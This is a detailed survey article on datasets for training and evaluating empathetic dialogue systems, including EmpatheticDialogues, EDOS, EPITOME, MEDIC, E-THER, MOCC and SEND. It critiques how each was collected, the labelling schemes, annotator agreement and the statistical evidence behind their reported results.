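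Chats could run from four to eight utterances, but most workers stopped at the minimum, and the average was 4.31. After the first rounds, workers had to choose among the three emotion words with the fewest conversations so far, so most words cover about 3% of the dataset, from 1.9% for "faithful" to 5.1% for "surprised". This gives a model training examples of feelings that rarely come up in ordinary talk. The rule may also have led some workers to write about a feeling for which they had no good story.

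A small group of workers wrote a large share of the text. The median number of conversations per worker was eight and the mean was 61. The team limited frequent workers to 100 conversations, but only after collecting about 10,000. Each Speaker's conversations are all in one group (training, validation or test), which keeps a situation from appearing in two groups. This rule doesn't cover Listeners, so a prolific Listener's habits could appear in both the training and test data.

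### The original experiment

Rashkin and colleagues tested two kinds of chatbot. Retrieval models choose from existing replies, while generative models write new ones word by word. Both kinds first learned from 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. The team then let some retrieval models choose replies from EmpatheticDialogues, and fine-tuned (further trained) some models of both kinds on that dataset.

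The team recruited 221 workers to rate single replies to conversations from the test set. The workers scored each reply from 1 to 5 on empathy (whether it showed understanding of the person's feelings), relevance (whether it suited the conversation), and fluency (whether it was easy to understand). Each model received at least 100 ratings, and the averages have a standard error of about 0.1.

| Source of the reply | Fine-tuned on EmpatheticDialogues | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
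|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from Reddit replies | No | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Retrieval from Reddit replies | Yes | 2.51 | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| Retrieval from EmpatheticDialogues replies | No | 3.45 | 3.55 | 4.47 |
| Retrieval from EmpatheticDialogues replies | Yes | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
| Generative model | No | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Generative model | Yes | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| The human Listener | | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

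Fine-tuning raised the generative model's empathy rating by almost a full point. Fine-tuning took about an hour on one graphics processor, compared with two days on 32 processors for the Reddit training. A larger generative model without fine-tuning scored 2.84, so suitable data helped more than extra size. When a user said that someone had come to their door with a gun, the Reddit-trained model's reply questioned whether the user was joking. After fine-tuning, its reply was "Oh no! What did you do?"

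For retrieval models, the set of replies they chose from mattered most. Switching from Reddit replies to EmpatheticDialogues replies raised the empathy rating from 2.82 to 3.45 without further training. Fine-tuning a model that still chose from Reddit replies lowered its rating to 2.51. The model had apparently learned to choose well among the workers' replies, but not to find empathetic ones on Reddit.

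It is less clear that the empathy rating measures empathy in particular. In another test, the researchers put a predicted emotion word in front of the model's input, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" For comparison, they did the same with a topic label from a classifier trained on internet newsgroups. In a retrieval model based on BERT, a language model from Google, the emotion word raised the empathy rating from 3.71 to 3.93, and the topic label raised it to 4.03. The difference is within the margin of error. If raters were responding mainly to emotional understanding, the emotion word should have helped more than the topic label.

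*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason for doubt. Three experts rated conversations using the same three questions, and their average agreement was 0.41 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. This was the lowest agreement among the four rating schemes tested. Ratings on the three questions also overlapped so much that any two accounted for over 90% of the variation in the third. The gains in the original experiment are large enough to show that the dataset improved the replies, but the ratings can't show whether the replies became more empathetic or just better in general.

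Language models have overtaken people on ratings similar to the one in which the human Listener scored 4.19, a score that seemed far off for models in 2018. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set of 2,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues, each with one human reply and replies from four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Human raters scored each reply as bad, okay or good, and generally rated the models' replies higher than the human ones. These models are now several generations old, so training a current model to imitate the Listeners in EmpatheticDialogues could well lower its ratings.

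### No label for the Listener's empathy

The original data label only the Speaker's situation, not the Listener's reply. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) therefore does not use them to detect empathy, but to predict the emotion word and to tell Speakers from Listeners.

The quality of the replies varies a lot. Rashkin and colleagues print ten randomly chosen conversations. In one, the Speaker says how happy a favourite meal makes them, and the Listener answers "nice" and then "really?" In another, a Speaker who chose "terrified" says their brother jumped out at them. The Listener asks what happened, then writes "lol" and asks whether the brother is younger or older. A model trained on the dataset learns from these replies just as it does from the Listener who sympathised about the rent.

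Researchers have since added their own labels. For *EmoStance* (2026), four language models each assigned an emoji and a confidence score to 99,556 utterances. Every utterance is therefore labeled, but by models outside the conversation, and an emoji records a reply's tone rather than whether the reply helped.

### A taxonomy of what Listeners do

The most influential addition describes the purpose of each reply. In *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (Welivita and Pu, 2020), an expert read 160 conversations, 20 for each of eight emotions, and labelled all 521 Listener sentences with what the Listener was trying to do. Welivita and Pu then merged similar purposes into 15 "response intents". The eight most common cover 83% of the sentences.

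| Response intent | Invented example | Share of Listener sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | "When did you find out?" | 24.4% |
| Acknowledging | "That sounds exhausting." | 22.5% |
| Agreeing | "Me too, I can't stand that." | 9.6% |
| Consoling (after bad news) | "I hope she gets better soon." | 7.9% |
| Encouraging (after good news) | "I bet you'll love it there." | 5.4% |
| Sympathizing | "I'm so sorry." | 5.4% |
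| Wishing | "Congratulations!" | 4.4% |
| Suggesting | "Maybe you could call him?" | 4.0% |
| Seven others, such as advising, sharing an experience and disapproving | "The same thing happened to me." | 16.5% |

Welivita and Pu then trained a classifier to label the whole dataset with the 32 emotions, the eight common intents and "neutral", 41 labels in all. Its output suggests that Listeners seldom answer a feeling with the same feeling or its opposite. They are more likely to ask a question or acknowledge what the Speaker said, whether the news is good or bad. Chatbot developers can apply this by having the system choose an intent first and then write a reply to match. The finding also counts against earlier systems that followed a fixed rule, such as always mirroring the user's emotion.

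The evidence for the automatic labels is weaker than the classifier's 66% accuracy suggests. To get enough training examples, Welivita and Pu searched the dataset for typical phrases, such as "me too" for agreeing and "sorry to hear" for sympathizing. This expanded the 521 hand-labelled sentences to about 7,000, so part of the accuracy probably comes from spotting those phrases. The classifier also reads one sentence at a time, although "I hope they find a vaccine soon" can console or encourage depending on what came before. Only one expert labelled the original sentences, so nobody knows how far a second would have agreed.

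Even a correct intent label shows only what kind of reply a Listener gave, not whether the reply was good or the Speaker felt understood. For example, the taxonomy labels both "Do you want to talk about it?" and the question about the brother's age as questioning.

### Debnath and Conlan's critique

*A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement* (Debnath and Conlan, 2023) concludes that the dataset contains short conversations about overtly emotional situations, which cover only a small part of empathy. This conclusion is sound, although some of the paper's arguments for it are flawed.

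They object that several of the 32 labels aren't emotions and don't come from the research that Rashkin and colleagues cite. They name seven, which cover about 19% of the training conversations: anticipating, confident, prepared, sentimental, trusting, caring and faithful. The objection is fair for "prepared" and "faithful", but not for "anticipating" and "trusting", because anticipation and trust are among the eight basic emotions of the psychologist Robert Plutchik, whom Rashkin and colleagues do cite. Some of the resulting chats have little emotion for a Listener to respond to. In one labelled "confident", a Speaker who has researched how to build a chicken coop discusses breeds and noisy roosters.

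Debnath and Conlan also say that nobody verified the link between the emotion words and the situations. Rashkin and colleagues trained classifiers to guess the words from the written situations, though they didn't ask other people to do the same. The best classifier was right 48% of the time. Always guessing the most common word would be right about 5% of the time, so the written situations do carry information about the emotion words. Many of the errors may be between similar words such as "afraid" and "terrified", which the original paper suggests merging if a researcher wants broader categories.

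The Speaker chose the emotion word and wrote the description of the situation, and the Listener saw neither. The critique is wrong to describe both workers as receiving the situation but not the emotion word.

This mistake affects Debnath and Conlan's best-known figures. Of 19,306 situation descriptions in the training data, 1,015 (5%) contain the exact emotion word and 2,192 (11%) contain a word very close to it in meaning. Debnath and Conlan wrongly take this to mean that those participants received the label they were supposed to infer. Listeners never saw the descriptions, so they would have learned the word only if the Speaker repeated it in the chat, as some did. Such repetition is a minor flaw, since people often say in conversation that they are scared or proud.

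The overlap is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the dataset to test emotion recognition, because a model can score well by finding the label in the text. When Rashkin and colleagues removed every description that contained its own label, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 48% to 45%, so most of its success didn't depend on the label being there. However, they left in descriptions that contained close synonyms, such as "scared" for "afraid".

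The complaint that EmpatheticDialogues conversations are too short is well founded. Debnath and Conlan count an average of 4.3 turns per conversation, compared with 7.9 in DailyDialog and 7.4 in Persona-Chat. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations from websites for English learners, while in Persona-Chat paid workers play invented characters. In a typical EmpatheticDialogues conversation, the Listener replies only twice. A model can learn from this how to react to news, but not how to support someone through a long conversation or notice a change in their mood.

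Listeners also write less than Speakers, averaging 11.6 words and punctuation marks per utterance against 18.8. Welivita and Pu found a smaller gap, 13.7 against 17.9. Debnath and Conlan interpret the gap as a sign that Listeners are only about half as engaged, which doesn't follow, because someone who is listening well often says less than the person telling the story. The one-word replies are a better reason to doubt some Listeners' engagement than the average length.

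Their criticism of the original experiment is partly right. They suspect the researchers picked flattering examples for the raters, but the paper's appendix describes a random selection. They are right that rating one reply at a time can't show whether a chatbot stays empathetic over a whole conversation. The raters were also outsiders, so the experiment doesn't show how the replies would have felt to the Speakers.

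Finally, Debnath and Conlan propose that ordinary small-talk datasets are just as empathetic as EmpatheticDialogues, because natural conversation already involves understanding other people. They don't test this idea, and their examples of natural conversation are questionable, since DailyDialog comes from language-learning sites and Persona-Chat from role play. In the retrieval results, Reddit replies scored 0.6 points lower on empathy, which is evidence against the idea for Reddit at least. It remains unclear whether EmpatheticDialogues is better than DailyDialog or Persona-Chat.

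### From film subtitles to EDOS

Collecting conversations by hand is expensive, and Welivita's group at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, wanted far more than 25,000 of them. *A Large-Scale Dataset for Empathetic Response Generation* (Welivita, Xie and Pu, 2021) describes the five steps they took to build EDOS (Emotional Dialogues in OpenSubtitles) from a public collection of film and television subtitles.

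1. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so the researchers trained a program to judge whether two neighbouring sentences belong to the same turn. It was right 77% of the time. They started a new dialogue wherever more than five seconds passed without speech. After cleaning, they had about 4 million dialogues.
2. They ran the classifier trained on EmpatheticDialogues over these dialogues and kept the million with the most confident labels.
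3. For each of the 41 labels, they took 250 easily readable dialogues from the cleaned collection, 10,250 in all, that the classifier had labelled with at least 90% confidence. Three online workers labelled the last turn of each dialogue by choosing from the classifier's top three guesses or entering another label. At least two workers agreed on 8,913 dialogues, which became the seed data. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46.
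4. They added unlabelled dialogues that closely resembled the seed dialogues, along with others that an early version of a new classifier had labelled with high confidence. This brought the labelled set to about 14,000.
5. They trained the final classifier on this set, with the preceding turns as context, and used it to label every turn in the million dialogues.

The automatic additions in the fourth step brought little benefit. The preprint *Fine-grained Emotion and Intent Learning in Movie Dialogues* reports that the classifier was 65.2% accurate when trained on the workers' labels alone and 65.0% accurate with all the additions, although its macro F1 rose from 0.633 to 0.639.

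### What 65% accuracy means for a million dialogues

The classifier's 65% accuracy on the test is good for a choice among 41 labels, since random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. But if it is equally accurate on the 2,829,426 turns in EDOS, about 990,000 of them have the wrong label. If errors are independent, all three labels in a three-turn dialogue would be right about 27% of the time.

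The true error rate could be higher or lower. The test dialogues came from the seed data, which the researchers had selected for readability and for the earlier classifier's confidence, so ordinary film dialogue is probably harder. The workers also saw the earlier classifier's guesses first, which may have influenced their answers. They entered a different label for only 425 of the 10,250 dialogues. But the test gave every label equal weight, while 30% of the turns in EDOS are labelled "questioning". Questions are usually easy to recognise, so they may raise the overall accuracy.

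Some of the errors will do little harm, because a chatbot trained on an "angry" line labelled "furious" still learns roughly how the speaker feels. But a model trained on EDOS will also learn any errors that follow a pattern, and more data won't remove them. One likely source of these errors is the list of labels, which came from polite conversations between paid workers. Some workers who labelled film dialogue suggested adding "commanding" and "accusing". The classifier has no such labels, so it must assign every order and accusation in a million film dialogues to an emotion, a supportive intent or "neutral".

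The missing speaker names cause another problem. When the program in the first step splits one character's speech in two, the second half looks like a reply to the first. A chatbot trained on such a pair learns to continue the user's speech rather than answer it.

Welivita and colleagues defend the quality of EDOS partly by showing that its emotions and intents are distributed similarly to those in EmpatheticDialogues. This is weak support because some of the similarity comes from their method. They used a classifier trained on EmpatheticDialogues to select the million dialogues and to suggest labels for the seed data.

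### Two datasets called EDOS

The preprint's OSED counts "neutral" as a ninth intent but otherwise matches the EDOS of the 2021 paper, with the same number of turns and the same classifier accuracy. A different dataset from the same laboratory, described in *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (Xie and Pu, 2021), is also called EDOS. The researchers again started with about 4 million subtitle dialogues, but kept the million with the highest average probability of expressing any of the 32 emotions. The labels come from the earlier classifier, which reads one sentence at a time, and workers provided no seed labels. This EDOS has 3,488,300 turns.

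Welivita and colleagues give 2,829,426 turns in their description of EDOS but 3,488,300, the figure for Xie and Pu's version, in their comparison with other datasets. Their results for chatbots trained on EDOS are also identical, to the last digit, to results in Xie and Pu's paper, so it is uncertain which dataset those results describe. Anyone who reports a result on "EDOS" should state the number of turns.

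### A million film dialogues against 25,000 written ones

In the most informative comparison, Xie and Pu tested their million emotional film dialogues against EmpatheticDialogues as training data. They trained a chatbot on about 3 million other subtitle dialogues, then fine-tuned one copy on each dataset. Online workers rated the replies to 6,000 test dialogues good, okay or bad, based on how emotionally appropriate they were.

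| Test dialogues | No fine-tuning, share rated good | Fine-tuned on emotional film dialogues | Fine-tuned on EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other film dialogues | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Emotional film dialogues | 31% | 29% | 35% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 19% | 21% | 49% |

Training on the 25,000 conversations in EmpatheticDialogues gave better results, even on film dialogue, than training on a million emotional film dialogues, which made almost no difference. A likely reason is that film characters often threaten, tease or mislead each other, while the workers who wrote EmpatheticDialogues were at least trying to be kind. The result is also evidence against Debnath and Conlan's idea that any conversation is suitable for training.

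The way Xie and Pu selected raters may exaggerate the advantage. To check attention, they hid the human Listener's reply among the options for three EmpatheticDialogues conversations in each batch, and counted a worker's ratings only if the worker rated at least two of those three replies good or okay. This removes careless raters, but also people who dislike how the dataset's Listeners write.

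## Empathy labels on counselling and peer support

Neither EmpatheticDialogues nor EDOS records how much empathy a reply shows. Counselling researchers have rated empathy for decades, often with schemes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling common in addiction treatment. In one scheme, an observer gives the counsellor one empathy score for the whole session. *MEDIC* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists five datasets labelled with such schemes, none of them public. EPITOME and MEDIC apply similar ideas to single replies and short exchanges, and other researchers can get at least part of their data.

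### EPITOME's three mechanisms

For *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) collected 10,143 pairs of posts, each a message from someone seeking support and one reply. Of these, 7,062 came from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and 3,081 from 55 Reddit forums about mental health. The people replying were untrained volunteers.

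The labelling scheme, EPITOME, covers three ways of expressing empathy, which Sharma and colleagues call mechanisms. Annotators grade each one as none (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The examples in the table come from Sharma and colleagues, and all are replies to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Mechanism | Weak example | Strong example | None | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
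| Emotional reaction: expressing warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Interpretation: showing an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" | 71% | 3% | 26% |
| Exploration: asking about feelings or experiences the post doesn't mention | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 76% | 9% | 15% |

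Another reply to the same post might be "I'm so sorry, that sounds terrifying. What happened? Try to breathe slowly." The apology is a strong emotional reaction (2), "that sounds terrifying" is a strong interpretation (2), and "What happened?" is a weak exploration (1). The breathing tip adds nothing to the score because EPITOME doesn't count advice as empathy, so the total is 5 out of 6.

Eight freelance workers labelled the pairs after phone training and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. They also highlighted the words that justified each label. Cohen's kappa, averaged over all pairs of workers, was 0.69, which is high for empathy labels.

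Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. The average reply scored only 1.09 out of 6. People seeking support were 79% more likely to follow a replier after a reply with some empathy than after one with none. Replies with strong explorations received 44% fewer likes than replies without any, but 47% more answers, probably because people tend to answer questions. These are correlations based on automatic labels, so they don't show that empathy caused these reactions. They are still a reason not to treat likes as a measure of good support.

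### Agreement on questions and on understanding

Agreement differs widely between the mechanisms, which the average kappa of 0.69 does not show. When the experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues labelled a sample of the Reddit pairs, their median weighted kappa was 0.76 for explorations, 0.53 for emotional reactions and 0.29 for interpretations. Annotators can see the questions that mark an exploration, but for an interpretation they have to judge whether the reply shows understanding. The original workers found strong interpretations in 50% of the sampled conversations, and the experts in 20%. The experts had little training in the scheme, so more practice might have improved their agreement.

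A classifier can't learn a category well if few examples have that label. Only 115 of the 3,081 Reddit replies are labelled "weak" for interpretations. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, retrained the EPITOME classifier on the Reddit pairs and found that it never predicted "weak" for interpretations in 617 test replies, so it used only two of the scale's three points. It also failed to reliably distinguish between the replies in 16 pairs that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. Before using such a classifier to claim that a chatbot has become better at showing understanding, researchers should check that the classifier can detect the difference.

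Accuracy is misleading here too, because about 86% of the Reddit test replies contain no exploration. A program that always answered "none" would score 86% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.31, and two of the older neural networks that Sharma and colleagues tested got exactly those scores. Sharma and colleagues' own classifier reached 93% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.73, so it had learned to find explorations.

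For interpretations, the same classifier had a macro F1 of 0.63 on Reddit, and hiding the seeker's post made almost no difference, so its predictions seem to have depended only on the wording of the reply. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* cites an earlier finding that models trained on this data tend to ignore the post. Such a model would label "This must be terrifying" as an interpretation even if the seeker had written that they were bored.

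### MEDIC's sessions are role-played

MEDIC adds voices, faces and gestures, and its labels cover both the counsellor and the client. Later papers differ on whether its clients are real. Shen and colleagues describe psychotherapy sessions with counsellors and clients. Xiao and Wang (2025) call the sessions "authentic" in *Empathy Level Prediction in Multi-Modal Scenario with Supervisory Documentation Assistance*, but Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) list them as role-play in *MOCC-R1*.

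Zheng and colleagues are right. The videos come from a Chinese training course, and according to the original paper, both client and counsellor are played by counsellors from the company that runs it, who "acted out some cases that used to be real". The confusion is understandable, since the paper's abstract mentions only "face-to-face psychological counseling sessions", and Xiao and Wang are among MEDIC's authors. As with IEMOCAP, acting makes the data easier to share, but the client is played by a colleague who knows what good counselling looks like and may respond more cooperatively than a real client would.

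The course has 10 cases in 38 videos. Zhu and colleagues cut them into 771 clips averaging 53 seconds, each starting with the client speaking and ending with the counsellor's response. They gave every clip three labels:

- Expression of experience describes the client, from no feeling or experience expressed (0) to a strong emotion or a full account (2).
- Emotional reaction describes warmth or compassion from the counsellor. The scale was meant to run from 0 to 2, but no counsellor showed a strong reaction, so the data contain only 0 and 1.
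- Cognitive reaction describes how far the counsellor explains or explores the client's feelings and experiences, from 0 to 2. A strong reaction must also be accurate, a requirement that EPITOME lacks.

Five Chinese-speaking students labelled the clips after three hours of training and a test. Two of them watched each clip, and a third settled any disagreements. Before the third student's decisions, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.76 for expression of experience, 0.70 for emotional reaction and 0.71 for cognitive reaction. The students could judge only from the clips whether the counsellor had understood the client, because nobody asked the person playing the client.

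The counsellor shows no emotional reaction in 60% of the clips, but no cognitive reaction in only 25%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that modern counsellors rely more on showing understanding than feeling. They may be right, but their evidence comes from one company's teaching videos.

The table shows the accuracy with different inputs of SWAFN, the best overall of the three models they tested. The first row shows the score for always predicting the most common label in the test set.

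| Input | Client's expression of experience | Counsellor's emotional reaction | Counsellor's cognitive reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always the most common label | 41% | 55% | 44% |
| Video | 64% | 59% | 47% |
| Audio | 70% | 72% | 61% |
| Text | 86% | 77% | 69% |
| Text and audio | 85% | 78% | 71% |
| Text, audio and video | 86% | 74% | 78% |

Text is the most informative single channel for all three labels. For emotional reaction, combining text, audio and video did worse than text alone, although Zhu and colleagues say the combination works best. For cognitive reaction, adding video to text and audio raised accuracy by seven points, but adding it to text alone lowered accuracy by one. The models also tended to rely on clip length, which suggests that their scores overstate how well they interpret the conversation.

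### What a test on 155 clips can show

Some of these ups and downs may be chance, because the test set is tiny. Zhu and colleagues split the clips 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets. A fifth of 771 is about 154, and the actual test set has 155 clips. If a model labels 80% of 154 clips correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 154) = 0.032

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 percentage points, either way, so the model's accuracy on a large supply of similar clips could plausibly be from 74% to 86%. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the clips as independent, and many of them show the same two people discussing the same problem. The paper doesn't report whether clips from one session can appear in both the training and test sets. If they can, the scores are also weak evidence of how accurate the model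 would be with unfamiliar counsellors.

Xiao and Wang's December 2025 study illustrates the problem. Each video in the course comes with a supervisor's written comments on the client's problem and the counsellor's empathy. Xiao and Wang summarised each comment as a mixture of ten topics, using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. During training, their system had to predict both this mixture and the empathy labels from the conversation. It didn't see the comments during testing. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points for expression of experience, 3.9 for emotional reaction and 3.3 for cognitive reaction, to between 82% and 88%.

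Each gain amounts to five or six clips. Both versions of the system faced the same test, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many clips changed in each direction. A net gain of six clips would be unlikely to arise by chance if the comments led the system to correct six errors and introduce none (p = 0.03), but it could easily arise by chance if the system corrected 12 and introduced six (p = 0.24). Gains on all three labels are encouraging, but the idea needs a larger test.

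Xiao and Wang also ran a text-only version on EPITOME's Reddit pairs without retraining it. It was 74% accurate on emotional reactions, 72% on interpretations and 79% on explorations. Its F1 scores for the last two aren't comparable with those of Sharma and colleagues' classifier, though Xiao and Wang point out that theirs are higher, because they describe theirs as weighted and Sharma and colleagues report macro F1. Always answering "none" for explorations would give 86% accuracy and the same weighted F1 as their system, 0.79. What the system learned from acted Chinese counselling therefore carried over to some of the Reddit labels, but the results don't show that it did for explorations.

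### Mismatch between words and face

A helper may need to notice that a person looks more upset than their words suggest. *E-THER* (Tahir, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) labels such mismatches directly. A registered clinical psychologist held one session with each of 18 volunteers aged 19 to 72. The recordings total about five hours and contain 789 pairs of utterances, each with one by the volunteer and one by the psychologist.

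Three trained raters marked whether the client's face matched what the client said. They used "minimizing" when the face showed more distress than the client admitted, and "contradiction" when the two conflicted, such as a smile during a sad story. They found a mismatch in 161 pairs, or 20%. They also rated the client's engagement, valence, arousal (activation) and dominance. A psychologist checked 100 of the pairs for a mismatch and agreed with the raters on 92 (Cohen's kappa 0.76). These are still observer labels, so a smile marked as a contradiction could be embarrassment, habit or politeness.

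The labels are a useful addition, but the evidence that they improve chatbots is weak. Tahir and colleagues trained vision-language models on 16 of the conversations, giving extra weight to pairs with a mismatch, and tested them on 60 pairs from the other two. Removing this weighting made no statistically significant difference to one model, VideoLLaVA, and lowered one of the four main scores of another, IDEFICS2.

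Both models beat GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, on "empathic authenticity", but that score is partly a count of words such as "right", "okay" and "interesting". A model trained on transcripts of a psychologist who talks this way will use them more. No human judged the replies, and the tests scored their wording rather than whether a model had detected a mismatch.

### Longer sessions in MOCC

MEDIC's clips are short, and E-THER's sessions come from a single psychologist. MOCC, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in September 2026, has 482 English-language sessions with 154 counsellors whose credentials the team verified. The recordings total about 203 hours and come from YouTube and Alexander Street, a subscription video service. Some clients are real, and counsellors, students or conference participants play the others.

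The team divided the sessions into 3,709 dialogues, each about one problem and averaging 22 turns. Five language models proposed where each dialogue should begin and end and what problem it concerned. If at least three agreed, the team accepted the result automatically. Otherwise, a clinical team decided.

MOCC has no human labels for empathy. It mainly supplies real counsellors' responses for models to imitate, on the assumption that a qualified counsellor's next sentence is a good one. Zheng and colleagues compared models with counsellors by running an EPITOME-based classifier on both sets of responses. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the counsellors far more on explorations than on interpretations or emotional reactions. Training on MOCC narrowed the gap considerably. The measure doesn't show whether the general-purpose models asked too many questions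 or too few, and a response that matches a counsellor's score isn't necessarily helpful.

MOCC's mixture of real and simulated clients is a compromise between fictional and real sessions. *Towards Multimodal Emotional Support Conversation Systems* (2024) describes MESC, a dataset drawn from *In Treatment*, a television drama about a psychotherapist. *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026) instead uses 106 recorded sessions with 88 real patients, but the recordings stay on secure servers to protect privacy.

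### Questions and advice outside counselling

A model can learn from counselling data to recognise techniques such as naming a feeling or asking about it, in conversations where one person has come for help. These data are a less reliable guide to conversation between friends, where both people have needs and either may want advice, a joke or a change of subject.

Omar would probably score 1 or 2 points out of 6 on EPITOME for his answer to Ines: "You worked so hard for that. Do you want to talk about it, or shall we just go out?" He names no feeling of his own and only hints at hers in his first sentence. Sharma and colleagues don't count an offer to talk as an exploration, because it doesn't ask about a feeling or experience. A reply that combined the three strong examples from their table would score 6 but would sound odd coming from a flatmate.

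Advice is harder to score. EPITOME gives it no credit, which makes sense for strangers answering someone in distress, because quick advice can seem dismissive. But a friend who asks how to handle a landlord may feel ignored by someone who only reflects their worry back. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Sharma and colleagues present "Have you considered trying meditation?" as a strong exploration in one of their rewritten replies, although it is advice phrased as a question.

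Among the schemes that Kumar and colleagues compare, one rates practical advice as a form of support, while another rates unsolicited advice as a fault. The schemes also differ in how they rate people who mention their own experience. EPITOME can count "I also have anxiety attacks" as part of a strong interpretation, but one of the other schemes gives a lower rating to people who shift the focus to themselves.

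Emotional restraint may not transfer well to everyday conversation either. A model that copied MEDIC's counsellors would never show a strong emotional reaction, but as Zhu and colleagues point out, a listener in everyday conversation might laugh out loud at a funny story. Counselling and peer-support data also contain little good news, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model can express happiness for someone.

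EPITOME grades every reply as if the message called for empathy, but people don't always agree on when it does. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026), annotators judged whether health questions called for an emotional reaction or an interpretation, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.46. Researchers nevertheless use EPITOME outside mental health. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), for example, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro applied it to conversations with a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. A low score there could mean that the chatbot's replies lacked empathy or that the user only wanted a training plan.

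The person who received the reply could help settle such cases, but neither EPITOME nor MEDIC includes that person's label. Sharma and colleagues chose not to ask people in distress to rate the replies, partly because of the ethical risks. Evidence from another dataset suggests that the missing ratings matter. Kumar and colleagues compared expert ratings of supportive replies with the support seekers' own ratings and found a median weighted kappa of 0.11. Crowd workers agreed more with the support seekers, at 0.33, though the researchers suspect that this is because both groups rated generously.

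## Storytellers and listeners who rate their own feelings

Self-ratings are uncommon in research on detecting empathy. Hasan and colleagues list 11 datasets of individual responses, such as essays and emails. Five of them use self-ratings, and four of those are versions of NewsEssay. Four datasets of stories and conversations also use self-ratings. In SEND, people rate how they felt while telling a story from their own life, and in OMG-Empathy they rate how they felt while listening to one. Empathic Conversations includes both self-ratings and the conversation partner's opinion. In EmpathicStories++, people rate how much empathy they felt towards a stranger's written story.

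### SEND's storytellers and observers

Ong and colleagues recruited volunteers from a suburban community on the US West Coast and asked them to think of the three most positive and three most negative events they would be comfortable describing on camera. The experimenter left the room, and the volunteers talked about each event for as long as they liked. Afterward, they watched each recording and moved a slider to show how they had felt while telling the story.

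The team chose 193 clips by 49 people, keeping only those in which the teller's face stayed in view and the story was emotional and coherent. The clips average two and a quarter minutes and cover events such as getting a puppy, a sports injury, parents fighting and a long break-up. The team left out sensitive subjects such as mental health and suicide. This protects the tellers, but it means researchers can't use SEND to test a model on some of the stories a support service would most need to understand.

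The team also had 700 online workers watch eight clips each and rate how the person seemed to feel while speaking, rather than during the event they described, since someone may laugh about an injury that was miserable at the time. After removing inattentive workers, the team had about 20 curves per clip and averaged them, giving more weight to observers whose curves correlated with everyone else's. This weighting limits the influence of careless raters, but also of anyone who noticed something the others missed.

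Ong and colleagues trained and tested their models on this average but don't report how closely it matched the tellers' own ratings. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a later study that uses SEND, also takes its labels from the online workers.

### What the concordance correlation coefficient penalises

Ong and colleagues score predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which takes account of level and spread as well as shape. Suppose someone's true ratings are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is 1, but each curve has a variance of 0.0267 and the squared difference between their means is 0.04, so

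CCC = (2 × 0.0267) / (0.0267 + 0.0267 + 0.04) = 0.57

This calculation divides by the number of ratings, three, to get the variance. Software that divides by one less would give 0.67, but the difference is negligible for curves with hundreds of ratings.

The CCC also penalises predictions that vary less than the actual ratings, and it is 0 if the predictions are constant. If the model had predicted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation would again be 1 and the means would match, but the CCC would be 0.8 because the predictions rise only half as far as the ratings.

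The same error lowers the CCC more when a person's ratings barely change. If a prediction has the right shape and spread but is 0.1 too high throughout, the CCC is 0.95 when the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.33 when the standard deviation is 0.05. A low average CCC can therefore come partly from people who hardly moved the slider.

### The human benchmark

Ong and colleagues measured how well people do at this task by comparing each observer's curve with the combined curve of the other observers. The average CCC on the test clips was 0.50, so people who watched the same video agreed only moderately. The table compares this score with those of two neural networks, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a variational recurrent neural network (VRNN).

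| Input | LSTM | VRNN | Individual observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.14 | 0.15 | |
| Video | 0.17 | 0.14 | |
| Text | 0.40 | 0.42 | |
| Text, audio and video | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Two older methods reached at most 0.08. The words were by far the most useful input, and adding the voice and face made both networks worse. One likely reason is that 114 training clips are too few for a network to learn which of the many extra measurements matter.

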